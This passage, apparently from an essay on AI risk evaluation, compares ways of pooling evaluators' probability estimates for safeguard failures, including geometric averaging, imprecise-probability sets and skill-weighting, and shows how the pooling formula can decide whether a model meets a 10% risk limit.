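Geometric averaging can distort probabilities on which the evaluators agree. Suppose both evaluators think each of two safeguards fails half the time, independently, so both put joint failure at 25%. They disagree only about what would follow. One thinks a joint failure would lead to a power cut 90% of the time and to a theft 10% of the time, and the other thinks the reverse. Geometric averaging over the separate outcomes puts the probability of joint failure at 16.7% and of each safeguard failing at 44.4%. Under these averaged probabilities, the safeguards are no longer independent,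 and joint failure is less likely than either evaluator thinks.

Elkin and Wheeler propose keeping both opinions as a set. In the original example, each safeguard then has a 10–50% chance of failing, and the chance that both fail is 1–25%. The safeguards are independent under both opinions, so learning that one has failed leaves the range for the other at 10–50%.

Rush Stewart and Ignacio Ojea Quintana also pool opinions into a set in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling with Imprecise Probabilities* (2018), but they include every weighted average of the opinions, which leaves the bounds unchanged. The set now contains the equal average, under which the safeguards' failures are linked, so the safeguards are no longer independent under every prior. But the range for the second safeguard is still 10–50% whether the first fails or holds, so in terms of ranges each remains irrelevant to the other.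 Whether that is enough depends on what the evaluators meant by agreeing that the safeguards were independent.

*Learning and Pooling, Pooling and Learning* (2018) shows that with this method, people get the same result whether they pool their opinions before or after conditioning on new evidence. With ordinary averaging, the order matters. If the evaluators first learn that one safeguard has failed and then average their estimates for the other, they get 30%. If they average first, they get 43%. Two offices that received the same opinions and evidence could therefore publish different risks only because one averaged the opinions before learning of the failure and the other did so afterward.

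The usual objection to sets is that they are too wide to be useful. A range of 1–25% doesn't show whether the model meets a 10% limit for joint failure. Adding evaluators can widen the range but can't narrow it. A third evaluator who thinks that each safeguard fails 90% of the time, again independently, would widen it to 1–81%. In a panel of 272, the two most extreme members could determine the bounds for a risk, and the other 270 could all change their minds without affecting the range as long as they stayed within it.

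This is a serious problem for large panels, and I don't think the defenders of sets have a complete answer to it. But single numbers are less decisive than they look. With a limit of 10%, the model fails if the organisation uses the ordinary average of 13%. It passes if the organisation averages each safeguard separately and gets 9%, or uses the geometric average and gets 6.25%. Whether the model passes therefore depends on the formula, and a reader who sees only the final number can't tell that it does.

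Forecasters in some fields avoid the problem by giving more weight to whoever has predicted best. Jackson and colleagues recommend looking to weather and climate science, where researchers weight models by their predictive skill. This requires outcomes to compare with the predictions. There may eventually be enough outcomes for common cyberattacks, but Jackson and colleagues note that the catastrophes risk models are meant to anticipate haven't happened.

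Evaluators can still answer some questions with a wide set of probabilities. Suppose the organisation can make only one of two improvements: halving the first safeguard's failure rate or cutting the second's by a fifth. The first would reduce the risk of joint failure from 1% to 0.5% according to one evaluator, and from 25% to 12.5% according to the other. The second would reduce it to 0.8% and 20% respectively. Both evaluators therefore prefer the first improvement, even though one's estimate of the risk is 25 times the other's. Jackson and colleagues regard this kind of agreement about the order of options as valuable in itself. It doesn't settle whether to release the model, since the new range of 0.5–12.5% still includes the 10% limit.
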